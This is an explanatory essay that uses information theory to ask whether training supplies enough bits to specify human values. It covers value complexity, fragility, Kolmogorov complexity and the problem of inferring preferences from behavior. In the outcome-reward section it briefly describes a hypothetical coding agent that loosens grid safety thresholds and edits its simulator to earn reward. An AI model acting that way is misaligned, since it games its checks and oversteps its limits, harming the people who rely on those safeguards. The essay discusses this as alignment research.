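# How much information training supplies about human values, and how much is needed

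## What is being compared, and the terms needed to compare it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. One of its older arguments for expecting failure compares how much information it takes to specify what humans value with how much training gives a system about those values. If the first amount is much larger than the second, a capable system could finish training with goals that fit everything its developers taught it but still lead to terrible outcomes. Information theory defines a unit of information, the bit, so in principle one can calculate and compare the two amounts.

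### The argument and the main reply

The first half of the argument owes its usual form to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style page last revised in 2016. His claim is that an AI built to do the right thing "without further looking at humans" would have to contain a large amount of data about what to prefer. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post by the researcher Katja Grace, describes the traditional case as a pair of claims: it is hard to write down what kind of future people want, and most futures that fit a slightly wrong description are worthless. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

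1. Goals compatible with human values take N bits to specify.
2. Training supplies fewer than N bits about those values.
3. So training leaves the system's goals open.

"Open" has a numerical meaning here, since each missing bit doubles the number of candidate goals that fit the training equally well. Yudkowsky imagines a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and a set of labeled examples that leaves 50 of those bytes ambiguous. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so about 10^120 specifications would fit the examples. To conclude that these specifications are bad, Yudkowsky needs the separate claim that value is fragile, meaning that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. Someone who accepts all three steps above but rejects fragility need not be very worried.

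In his talk *The big picture of alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth put the argument in terms of bits. He said the central challenge is to get enough information about human values to narrow a search space down to solutions compatible with them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most recent formal version in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a designer who wants a highly capable agent to maximize a fixed objective safely must supply a prohibitively large number of bits about what the designer prefers. These conditions are strong. The basic theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other outcome is.

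The main reply is that human text already carries most of the N bits. People write constantly about what they want, resent, forgive and regret, and a language model (a system trained to predict text) has to capture a good deal of this to predict well. On this view, later training needs to supply only a pointer, a short signal that picks out something the model already represents. Yudkowsky's qualifier leaves room for this reply, since the developers of a language model did go on looking at humans, at great length. The counter-reply is that a model can represent human values accurately without having goals that depend on them.

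### Bits

A bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose developers want one goal out of 1,024 candidates, numbered 1 to 1,024. The answer to "is its number above 512?" leaves 512 candidates, a second well-chosen question leaves 256, and after ten answers one candidate remains. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the goal takes 10 bits to specify.

But ten answers are enough only if they are all relevant, new and reliable. An answer about something unrelated to the goals, such as the weather, rules out no goals. Repeating a question rules out no more goals, so asking the first question ten times still leaves 512. If the person answering makes mistakes, each answer makes some goals less likely without ruling them out. With an error rate of 11%, an answer provides about half a bit, and the developers need at least 20 answers to be nearly sure of the goal. Counting a million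 human ratings as a million bits assumes that all of them meet these conditions.

In the discussion under Wentworth's talk, a commenter objected that information about human values is everywhere, in whatever a camera records and in anything on the internet, and that the real difficulty is using it to give an AI any particular aim. Wentworth answered that a bit is the ability to narrow a search by a factor of two, so if nobody can use the data to narrow the search, nobody has that information yet. He conceded that the hard part is less getting enough bits than getting bits that are about human values. Both were describing the same obstacle, but they would count the available information differently, because Wentworth's definition excludes data nobody can use and the commenter's includes it.

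### Entropy, mutual information, KL divergence and channel capacity

Candidates are seldom equally likely. *Entropy* extends the count to uneven cases. It is the average number of bits gained by learning which possibility is true, and its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities. For the 1,024 equally likely goals, it is 10 bits. If goal number 7 has a one-half probability of being the wanted goal and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 6 bits. Entropy also measures how much a question is expected to reveal, which is little when the answer is predictable. If only one of the 1,024 equally likely goals would produce a "no", the answer gives about a hundredth of a bit on average.

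*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. If X is what people really prefer on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question and Y is the answer a rater records, the mutual information is 1 bit for a perfect rater, half a bit for the rater with an 11% error rate, and zero for a rater who clicks at random. Marklund and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much an AI's objective contains about its designer's preferences, and they show that a message of k bits can convey at most k bits of this information. So 10,000 choices between two answers supply at most 10,000 bits, whatever learning algorithm is used.

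*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its formula, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), gives the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. If a learner starts with 1,024 equally likely goals and becomes certain of one, the divergence of its final distribution from its initial one is 10 bits. If it had initially given that goal a probability of one half, the divergence would be 1 bit. The order of the distributions matters. If P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 0.53 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.74 bits.

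The KL divergence between the learner's beliefs after and before an answer, averaged over all possible answers, equals the mutual information. For any single answer, the two can differ greatly. A convincing wrong answer moves the learner as far as a convincing right one, so the distance training moves a model doesn't measure how much it has learned about human values.

*Channel capacity* is the most mutual information that a noisy source of signals can carry per use, given the best choice of inputs. The rater who errs 11% of the time is a channel with a capacity of half a bit per answer. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a two-stage channel, in which people compress their values into a judgment about the case at hand and then express that judgment in words or a rating. The second stage cannot restore information lost in the first.

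Capacity is the most information a channel can carry, and people easily mistake it for the amount delivered. One of Wentworth's commenters gave the example of a very fast connection to someone who speaks a different language, where the capacity is enormous but almost nothing gets across.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The measures so far describe uncertainty over a set of possibilities, whereas *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), describes a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object on a fixed reference machine. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Yudkowsky means this kind of complexity when he calls human values complex, and the value-complexity premise is the claim that no short description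 captures what humans care about.

Two properties of K affect any estimate of N. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the choice of reference machine changes K by at most an additive constant, and that no procedure can compute K exactly in general. Any program that works gives an upper bound, but there may always be a shorter one that nobody has found. An estimate of N based on actual descriptions of human values, such as a shelf of books, therefore tends to be too high, provided the books are sufficient.

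*Conditional complexity*, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can also read y. It can be much smaller than K(x). The online post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values may be learnable because evolution squeezed human motivation through narrow channels. A commenter on the post illustrated the difference between K(x|y) and K(x) with elephants. A language model probably represents "elephant" along one or a few internal directions, so one 16-bit number might be enough to pick out the concept, but the same 16 bits would be useless to an alien who had never heard of elephants.

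Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, makes conditional complexity computable by replacing the reference machine with a language model. In his simplest version, for models that answer without reasoning first, the complexity of an output is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the model produces it. A prompt is worth b bits for that output if it makes the output 2^b times as likely. For example, if a model gives a certain answer once in 1,024 attempts without a hint and once in two attempts with it, the hint is worth 9 bits. Pass warns that this value depends on which output is chosen as the target. If the target is a proof with a long random string attached, a prompt containing that string gets a very high value without contributing any mathematics. Similarly, an estimate of N can be inflated by including details of human life that no acceptable goal depends on.

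The formula log₂(1/p) also makes the two premises comparable. Premise 1 is usually about the complexity of one object, human values, while premise 2 is about information that reduces uncertainty. Suppose each candidate goal has a starting probability of 2^−K, where K is its complexity, so that goals with shorter descriptions are more likely. Then singling out a goal of complexity K takes about K bits of evidence, and the subtraction makes sense.

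The comparison makes sense only if both sides are measured from the same starting point, and mixing starting points is probably the easiest mistake to make. Measured from a blank machine, N is large, and everything that pretraining teaches about values counts as supply. Measured from a finished pretrained model, N may be much smaller, but what pretraining taught no longer counts as supply. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post by Roger Dearnaley, starts from a pretrained model and takes access to it as given, on the ground that developers will build one anyway. Comparing the large N with only the bits from human ratings shows a shortfall because it leaves out pretraining, the largest source.

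### The three stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, which overlap in practice.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In base 2 the penalty is measured in bits, so a token given a probability of 1/8 has a penalty of 3 bits. Estimating how much information pretraining supplies about human values requires the number of tokens, the bits per token, and an estimate of the fraction that concerns values rather than grammar or geography.

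Prediction alone does not make a model behave well. A University of Edinburgh lecture includes a prompt stating that hiring decisions should not depend on gender, then asking whether Amy or Adam should be CEO. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continued with "Adam", whereas a person would decline to choose without knowing more about them. This is one prompt and an old model, so it shows only that a model can predict text well and still behave badly.

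*Human feedback* is the demonstrations, comparisons, critiques or written rules that people supply to shape the model afterwards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of outputs, developers train a second network to predict those choices, and the model learns to increase a numerical reward derived from that network. Counting the information in human feedback requires the number of judgments and the bits in each. Compute budgets are a poor guide to either. According to the Edinburgh lecture, instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions that the model should follow, typically takes under 1% of the total training budget, but such a small stage could still supply the bits that matter most if it works as a pointer.

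*Outcome reward* is a single score at the end of an attempt, often just pass or fail, as when a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on a piece of code. A pass-or-fail score carries at most 1 bit, and only about 0.47 bits if the model passes 90% of the time. The score may also leave out things people care about. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator. Every score it receives is accurate, but the scores measure only outages and test results.

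### The steps of the comparison

The comparison takes ten steps. Each produces a figure for a final table that lists the bits needed beside the bits supplied. Several figures are accurate only to within a few powers of ten, so a shortfall is meaningful only if it is larger than that.

1. Fix the starting point and the tolerated error for "bits needed". The figure is the error rate that still counts as acceptable.
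2. Estimate N from what it takes to teach a person, in books or in years of experience.
3. Use the human genome as a limit on the part of human values that people inherit.
4. Count the bits about values in pretraining text.
5. Count the bits in human feedback, after removing noise and repetition.
6. Count the bits about values, as opposed to tasks, in outcome rewards.
7. Take from the mathematical proofs the minimum they demand, and check whether their assumptions hold for real training.
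8. Estimate N again with the pretrained model as the starting point, which gives the length of the pointer.
9. Estimate how many of the needed bits appear in no human data at all, for example because they concern situations that nobody has faced.
10. Estimate what share of the supplied bits affects the system's goals and not merely its knowledge of human values.

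## The premise that human values are complex

The size of N depends first on what the value-complexity premise claims. Yudkowsky builds the premise on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence can pursue almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. That thesis alone would not make alignment hard, because if a program that pursued human values were barely longer than one that made diamonds, developers could simply write it. The value-complexity premise adds that no such short program exists, so developers can't simply write one.

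### What the qualifier excludes

Yudkowsky's qualifier, "without further looking at humans", limits the premise to an AI that must be complete when its builders finish it. He summarizes the premise as "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". When a reader asked what "meta" meant, he gave the examples of an AI that notices ambiguities in labeled data and asks about them, and one that models human minds and what they want. Both learn their goal instead of starting with a hard-coded one. His earlier drafts explicitly exempt such systems, including any rule that learns complicated categories from labeled examples.

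A language model is a learner of this kind, because its developers write a fairly short training program and nearly all the complexity of the finished model comes from the data. So the premise is no reason to think that a language model cannot acquire human values. Matthew Barnett reaches the same conclusion in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), where he writes that the premise is a reason to have an AI learn values instead of hard-coding them, but is little evidence about whether alignment is hard. He quotes another page of Yudkowsky's encyclopedia, according to which a rule for working out human values from evidence is plausibly much simpler than the values themselves. According to the same page, as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal rule of this sort that survived criticism.

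The qualifier changes where the information comes from, but not how much the system's final goal has to contain or point to. In a note added in May 2024 to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that his point concerns what a superintelligence would have to want, and that he never thought it would fail to understand or predict human values. So for a language model, the premise is only about the size of N.

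Yudkowsky does draw one consequence for trained systems. He argues that factual reasoning has a short core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. This is how brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out how planets move. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on moral problems A, B and C may behave badly on an unfamiliar problem D. He had in mind training on a small but varied set of problems. Much of what people have written about right and wrong covers far more problems than that, so for a model trained on it, his warning applies mainly to situations unlike anything in the text.

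### Evolution left many drives

One argument for the premise comes from evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, but it gave people separate drives, such as hunger, affection and fear, rather than the single aim of leaving descendants. These drives operate whether or not they help anyone reproduce. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no reason to expect human values to reduce to one thing, or to each other.

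Yudkowsky illustrates this complexity with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some items look like means to others, which he tests by imagining an AI whose only goal is happiness. While it had little power, it might well give people more freedom, since freedom makes people a little happier. With great power it would have better options, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer have a reason to provide freedom. If people object to that outcome, they value freedom for itself.

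This is good evidence that people have many values, but weaker evidence that the values take many bits to specify. Frankena's whole list is 78 words long, or less than 5,000 bits uncompressed. Most of the complexity must therefore be in what the words mean. Yudkowsky accepts this when he says that many of the terms probably have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. Someone who already knows what friendship and justice are needs only the list, but a machine that starts from nothing also needs the definitions.

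### Simple goals that people reject

Another argument is that briefly stated goals keep producing results nobody wanted. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the device can't take instructions in English, so the user specifies the greatest possible distance between her and the building's center. A gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The user adds a rule against explosions, and she falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. Further rules would have to cover burns, trauma, the family dog, and whether one life is worth another. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

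People have also seriously proposed simple goals. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a mistake in his own proposal that a superintelligent machine should value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. The machine was supposed to learn what satisfaction looks like, so only the choice of target was simple.

These cases show that particular short goals fail, but not that every short goal does, and Yudkowsky says outright that there is no central demonstration of the general claim. He relies instead on a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings don't compress, and he puts the share that could shrink to 990 bytes at under 1 in 1,024. The real share is far smaller, below 1 in 10^23, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But the calculation applies to strings picked at random. Evolution and culture produced human values, and the products of regular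 processes can have much shorter descriptions than they appear to need. The counting argument therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who offers a simple formula, but it doesn't settle whether one exists.

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that people's failure to think of a simple goal is weak evidence that none exists, since the number of goals short enough to write by hand is enormous. In an online discussion, another participant claimed that even an AI that makes a cheeseburger on request would need detailed knowledge of people, for instance to avoid killing the neighbor's dog for meat. Dai answered that a short rule might be enough, such as one that penalizes anything consequential that crosses a set geographical boundary, except the cheeseburger. His example isn't fully convincing, because "consequential" would need a definition, which might be long. Still, narrow tasks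 with limited side effects plausibly take far fewer bits to specify than a goal for the whole future.

### Fragility is a separate claim

The third argument for the premise is that removing one value can ruin an otherwise good future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which spends the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He says he doesn't know whether the third mind is possible, and he claims that only some single losses would destroy all the value.

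All of this supports the fragility of value, not its complexity. A ten-digit phone number is simple, at about 33 bits, but one wrong digit makes it useless. An encyclopedia takes many millions of bits but is still useful with a typo on every page. If human values were like the encyclopedia, N could be huge and training could miss a good deal of that information without disaster.

Yudkowsky illustrates the fragility of human values with a phone number. If you dial nine of ten digits correctly, you reach a stranger, not someone 90% similar to your friend. But that happens because phone companies assign numbers without regard to personality. The comparison therefore assumes that a nearly correct description of human values wouldn't lead to a nearly acceptable result, which is the point in dispute.

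Dearnaley, in his post on the complexity of human values, argues that knowledge about how to treat people is like medicine or parenting in having a fairly small core of essentials and a long tail of minor detail. A doctor who believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds is dangerous even if he knows the rest of the textbook, but most textbook errors are less serious. Dearnaley guesses, without data, that a bad parent who wrote a book on parenting would get about 90% of the sentences right, and that above 99% the difference is between good parents and perfect ones. He also argues that evolved systems tend to contain feedback loops that keep a fault in one part from spreading to the others, so it would be odd if every part of human values were equally vital.

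Dearnaley names exceptions that matter for AI. Systems close to an engineering limit, such as aircraft, have a high proportion of essential parts, and so do systems under attack by an intelligent opponent. An AI that pushes hard toward a slightly wrong goal may put human society in a similar position, because it can move the world far from the conditions in which the minor details were unimportant. His conclusion therefore depends on the AI having the fundamentals right, continuing to try to improve its understanding, and making no drastic changes in the meantime.

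Yudkowsky's position also allows for a core of values that matter most. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would do the most damage, and says that humans might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. This suggests that the parts a system must get right could be much smaller than the whole, though he also thinks that such short words hide a lot of detail. Each of his examples removes one value completely, which may not be how learned values go wrong. A system trained on human writing, where people constantly complain of boredom, seems more likely to have a slightly distorted idea of boredom than none at all. His examples don't show how much harm such a distortion would do.

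Boredom is a disputed case. One possible objection is that any capable agent would avoid repetition, since agents that never explore fail to find better options. Yudkowsky answers in *Value is Fragile* that most such agents would explore only as much as is useful, and would then repeat the best thing they had found. People also want novelty for its own sake.

### Complex values and complex futures

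Dai argued that we can't safely infer complex values from the variety of human life, or a varied future from complex values. He imagined an alien with every ordinary human value plus one overwhelming desire, to fill the universe with matter that feels nothing but pleasure. While that desire is out of reach, the alien behaves like anyone else. If it passes its values to a superintelligent AI, the result is a very simple universe, even though the alien's values are more complex than a human's. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that simple aims can also have complex results, since the aim of winning at Go leads to very elaborate Go-playing programs. The richness of human culture is therefore poor evidence that human values are complex.

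Dai thought humans might resemble the alien more than they realize. Modest resources can satisfy most human desires, and perhaps only a few would keep growing with the resources of a galaxy. Those few would determine most of what the future looked like, and an AI with only those values might achieve almost everything people want. This would make the relevant N much smaller.

He noted that the idea works only if values are additive. Suppose easily satisfied desires contribute at most 10 units of value and the others can contribute up to 1,000,000. If the total is the sum, an AI that ignores the first group loses about 0.001% of it. If the total is the product, the AI loses everything. Yudkowsky's boredom example assumes something like a product, in which pleasure without novelty is worth nothing. So the size of N depends partly on how values combine, and neither writer has evidence that settles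 this.

### Whether values are simple after reflection

Some people think their real values are simple and the rest is habit. Dai also defended this possibility, arguing that the complexity evolution left in human behavior might not survive if a person's values are the ones they would endorse after long reflection. He got bored, for example, but saw no clear reason to make boredom something he valued for its own sake, and he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. On this view, a description of a gambling addict's values can leave out the addiction, even though it is complex behavior.

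Other participants replied that many values lead the people who hold them to keep them. A person who wants varied experiences and the safety of their family will usually reflect in a way that preserves both values. A counter-reply was that beliefs can have the same effect, which is no reason to think them true. The exchange leaves the matter open, but it weakens the evolutionary argument, which explains why human drives are complex but not why people should endorse all of them. Yudkowsky himself calls it coherent to suppose that only some values matter morally and that these form a manageable set.

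The most common candidate for a simple account of human values is total happiness. Greenberg and Ace object, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that if there is no objective moral truth, a person who values many things has no basis for saying they should put total happiness above the rest. This objection doesn't apply to people who believe in objective moral truth or who really care only about happiness. But even for them, "maximize total happiness" isn't a complete specification. It doesn't settle whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether a program that stores a larger reward number is happier, or how to compare infinite worlds. Dai replied that this argument would make nearly all goals complex, so it can't show that human values are especially complex. He conceded that it may be enough to show that developers are unlikely to get values right by writing them out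 by hand.

### What to ask of any statement of the premise

The complexity of human values can be measured only relative to a starting point and a tolerated error. Yudkowsky's remark that Frankena's list of values won't fit on one page of Python code takes a programming language as its starting point, with no knowledge of people. The remark can be true even if the list is very short for a system that already knows English and has read about human lives.

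The tolerated error varies even within Yudkowsky's writing. He says there may be no simple hand-coded goal that would achieve 90%, or even 20%, of the value the future could hold. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says that alignment is lethally difficult even if we ask only that an AI not be almost certain to kill everyone. A goal that leaves people alive may take far fewer bits than one that achieves 20% of the possible value. An argument that AI will kill everyone therefore needs an estimate of N for the lower standard, but most of the cases above, including the mind that replays one experience forever, concern the higher one.

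## Deciding what "bits needed" measures

The number of bits needed, N, is undefined until someone chooses a reference machine, a starting point, a limit on computing power, and an acceptable error. They also have to specify what the bits describe, because "human values" can mean several things.

### The reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints an object, so it depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every object x, where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in the two languages. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove it with a compiler. A Java compiler written in LISP, combined with the shortest Java program that prints x, also prints x. The LISP complexity of x is therefore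 at most its Java complexity plus the length of the compiler. The compiler is the same for every x, and the argument also works in the other direction.

Suppose the compiler takes 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. If human values take a billion bits, switching languages changes N by less than 0.1%. If the object is a 1,000-bit pointer, the compiler is 800 times as long as the pointer. This is why Grünwald and Vitányi treat the theory as describing how complexity grows with the length of a string, and call the statement that one string has complexity b, taken on its own, "not very meaningful".

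*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that the constant can also be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the string "0" stands for a complete and correct account of a person's values, and N would then be one bit.

A pretrained language model is a little like that language. When Pass uses a model as the reference machine, a prompt of a few words can specify a very complicated pattern of behavior. A compiler from that machine to an ordinary language has to contain the model or a way to rebuild it, and a model with ten billion 16-bit weights takes up 160 billion bits. The invariance theorem still holds, but its constant could be this large, which is too large to limit N in any useful way.

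### The starting point

Let V be a specification of human values, T a large body of web text, and M a model trained on T. K(V) is the complexity of V on its own, K(V|T) is its complexity given the text, and K(V|M) is its complexity given the model.

Anyone who has the text and the training program can rebuild the model, so K(V|T) can exceed K(V|M) by at most about the length of the training program, including its settings and random seed. In theory, then, the text is never a much worse starting point than the model, and it may be a better one, since the model retains only part of what the text contains.

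The difference K(V) − K(V|T) is, up to small corrections, the information the text contains about values. If K(V) were a billion bits and K(V|T) a million, the text would supply 999 million bits and later training would have to supply the other million. The size of the remainder for real models is an empirical question.

### Computing limits

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so one candidate for a short description of human values is a program that simulates the whole universe and then looks at the right place. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic meters, so an address to the nearest cubic meter takes about 270 bits, and a date to the nearest second takes about 60 more. The program would also need the laws of physics, the initial conditions, and enough information to pick out our history from all the possible outcomes of quantum chance, which might take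 far more bits than the rest. Whatever its length, no computer could run the program, so a learner that received it would know no more about how to treat people than before.

A natural fix is to count a program's running time as well as its length. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a measure, Kt, that adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. A program that runs for 10^30 steps gains only about 100 bits this way. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a measure that adds the number of steps itself, which would add 10^30 bits for the same program. The simplest rule to apply is a fixed limit, which counts only programs that finish with an amount of computing power developers could afford.

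Limiting computation also changes how useful a given starting point is. Suppose someone encrypts a long letter with a 128-bit key. With unlimited time, a short program can recover the letter from the encrypted file by trying every key until the result is readable, so the letter's conditional complexity given the file is small. On any realistic computer, the program also needs the key, which adds 128 bits. Human writing may imply things about human values that are similarly impractical to work out. This is one reason a trained model, whose developers have already done the computation, can be a much better starting point than the raw text in practice, even though it can't be much better in theory.

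Theorems about K don't automatically apply to real learners. Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, says that his analysis leaves out the problem of finding short programs efficiently. He adds that results with a time limit are often harder to obtain, because some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

### The tolerated error

A low-resolution copy of a photograph takes fewer bits than the original. *Rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, uses a distortion measure to score how bad it is to have the copy X̂ in place of the original X. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) defines the rate-distortion function R(D) as the smallest mutual information I(X;X̂) that keeps the expected distortion at or below D. R(D) is the fewest bits, on average, that a copy within this limit requires, and it never rises as D grows.

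Suppose human values were a list of 1,000 yes-or-no judgments, with every combination of answers equally likely. A copy of the list that may get a fraction δ of the answers wrong needs about 1,000 × (1 − H(δ)) bits. Here δ is at most one half, and H(δ) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability δ.

| Share of answers that may be wrong | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 919 |
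| 11% | 500 |
| 50% | 0 |

Allowing 1% of the answers to be wrong reduces the bits needed by only 8%, and allowing 11% reduces them by half. Reductions of this size hardly matter in a comparison that is accurate only to a few powers of ten.

The choice of distortion measure matters much more. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, describe it as usually a choice of which aspects of the original are relevant. A compressed sound file, for example, can drop frequencies that nobody hears. A measure that counts wrong answers treats a mistake about table manners like a mistake about murder, while a measure based on outcomes mostly ignores table manners. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) uses an outcome measure, the reward a learner loses by not taking the best action. Its learner looks for actions that are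 nearly as good but take much less information to identify. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely road conditions, each with its own best route. Naming the best route takes 10 bits. If 16 routes include a nearly optimal one for every condition, naming a good route takes only 4 bits.

The classical theory averages over many possible originals, so it requires a probability for each one. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, call this distribution "elusive" even for ordinary data, and it is more elusive for human values because there is only one humanity to observe. They work instead with a version for individual objects, in which the number of bits needed is the complexity of the simplest copy within the tolerated distortion. They also extend lossy compression to cases where the receiver already has some related data. The resulting quantity accounts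 for both the starting point and the tolerated error, and is probably the closest existing match to what the alignment argument needs.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the rate-distortion curve for an individual object can have almost any shape, subject to mild conditions, so it is much less predictable than the classical curve. Whether human values are fragile can then be understood as a question about the shape of their curve. If values are complex but robust, a short description already reduces the distortion to a tolerable level, and the remaining bits refine it. If they are fragile, the distortion stays catastrophic until almost all the bits are in place. No general theorem determines which curve human values have. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies three theoretical frameworks and finds conditions under which an agent with a catastrophic value function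 can get through an imperfect alignment technique. These conditions concern both the true values and the technique's accuracy, so an accuracy figure alone doesn't show that an agent is safe.

### Which values, and whose

Possible alignment targets are easy to confuse. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that researchers used values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's division of possible targets into instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and argues that "human values" doesn't name a unique or unchanging target.

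The number of bits needed depends on whether "human values" means what people say they want, what their choices indicate, or what they would want after ideal reflection. Stated preferences are the easiest to collect, but they can be a poor guide in new situations. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of American law, which once held that a landowner controlled the space above the land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the airplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. An AI with a perfect record of people's earlier views on land would have reached the wrong answer. It would have needed the reasons behind the rule to see that overflights took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible.

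*Revealed* preferences, which economists infer from choices, go wrong in another way. Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays, knowing that they will get the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two. Their choices would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. He adds that people can want things they don't like.

*Idealized* values would avoid both problems, and their complexity might be low, since "whatever people would endorse after long reflection" is a short phrase. But the phrase only names a process that nobody has run, so a learner with limited computing power may not be able to derive the resulting values from it.

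The number of bits needed also depends on how many people's values are being described. Suppose everyone shares 100 million bits of values and each person differs from the shared part by 1,000 bits. Describing one person takes little more than 100 million bits, but describing all eight billion people takes about 8 trillion. A rule for settling disagreements might be much shorter than a list of them, but it still has to be supplied. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a finding that standard methods for combining people's preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency requirements.

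### What behavior can't settle

The children with the treats illustrate a deeper problem with inferring values from choices. They would point the same way whether they wanted more treats and were bad at the test or wanted fewer treats and were good at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann generalize this. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function that represents what the person wants, and p is a planner that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if a learner knows the person's policy, meaning exactly what the person would do in every situation, it can't identify R, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

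The usual response to many explanations that fit the data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. Running p on R reproduces the policy, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. At least three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment, so they never make mistakes.
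- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option.

If the policy takes a million bits, each absurd account might take a few hundred more. A sensible account of the person also has to specify each of their biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include the size of the effect for each good. If specifying the biases makes the sensible account 100 bits longer than the absurd ones, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it about 10^30 times less likely.

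Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and they support this with evidence about biases and cultural differences but don't prove it. Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits a person's behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that pursues the opposite of any reward it receives. A short program can turn one pair into the other, so the two have about the same complexity. An AI that relied on simplicity could therefore end up working against everything the person wants. Penalizing running time doesn't remove the problem either.

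Once R and −R are the only candidates left, a single reliable bit decides between them, so this result doesn't show that N is large. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no amount of observed behavior, even combined with a general preference for simplicity, can supply that bit. It has to come from what they call normative assumptions, which are about what people tend to want or how they tend to err. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

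Their proof also doesn't rule out a language model that favors the sensible account. It shows that the two pairs differ in complexity by no more than a constant, and that constant is small only in languages that express a few basic operations briefly. If the sensible account were even 20 bits shorter than its rivals in a model trained on human writing, it would start out about a million times more likely. The proof doesn't address whether real models have such a bias.

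Observing a person's reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money and judge that Bob's cards are probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. The call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would differ. Observing that reasoning helps only if the observer can tell what each part of it represents.

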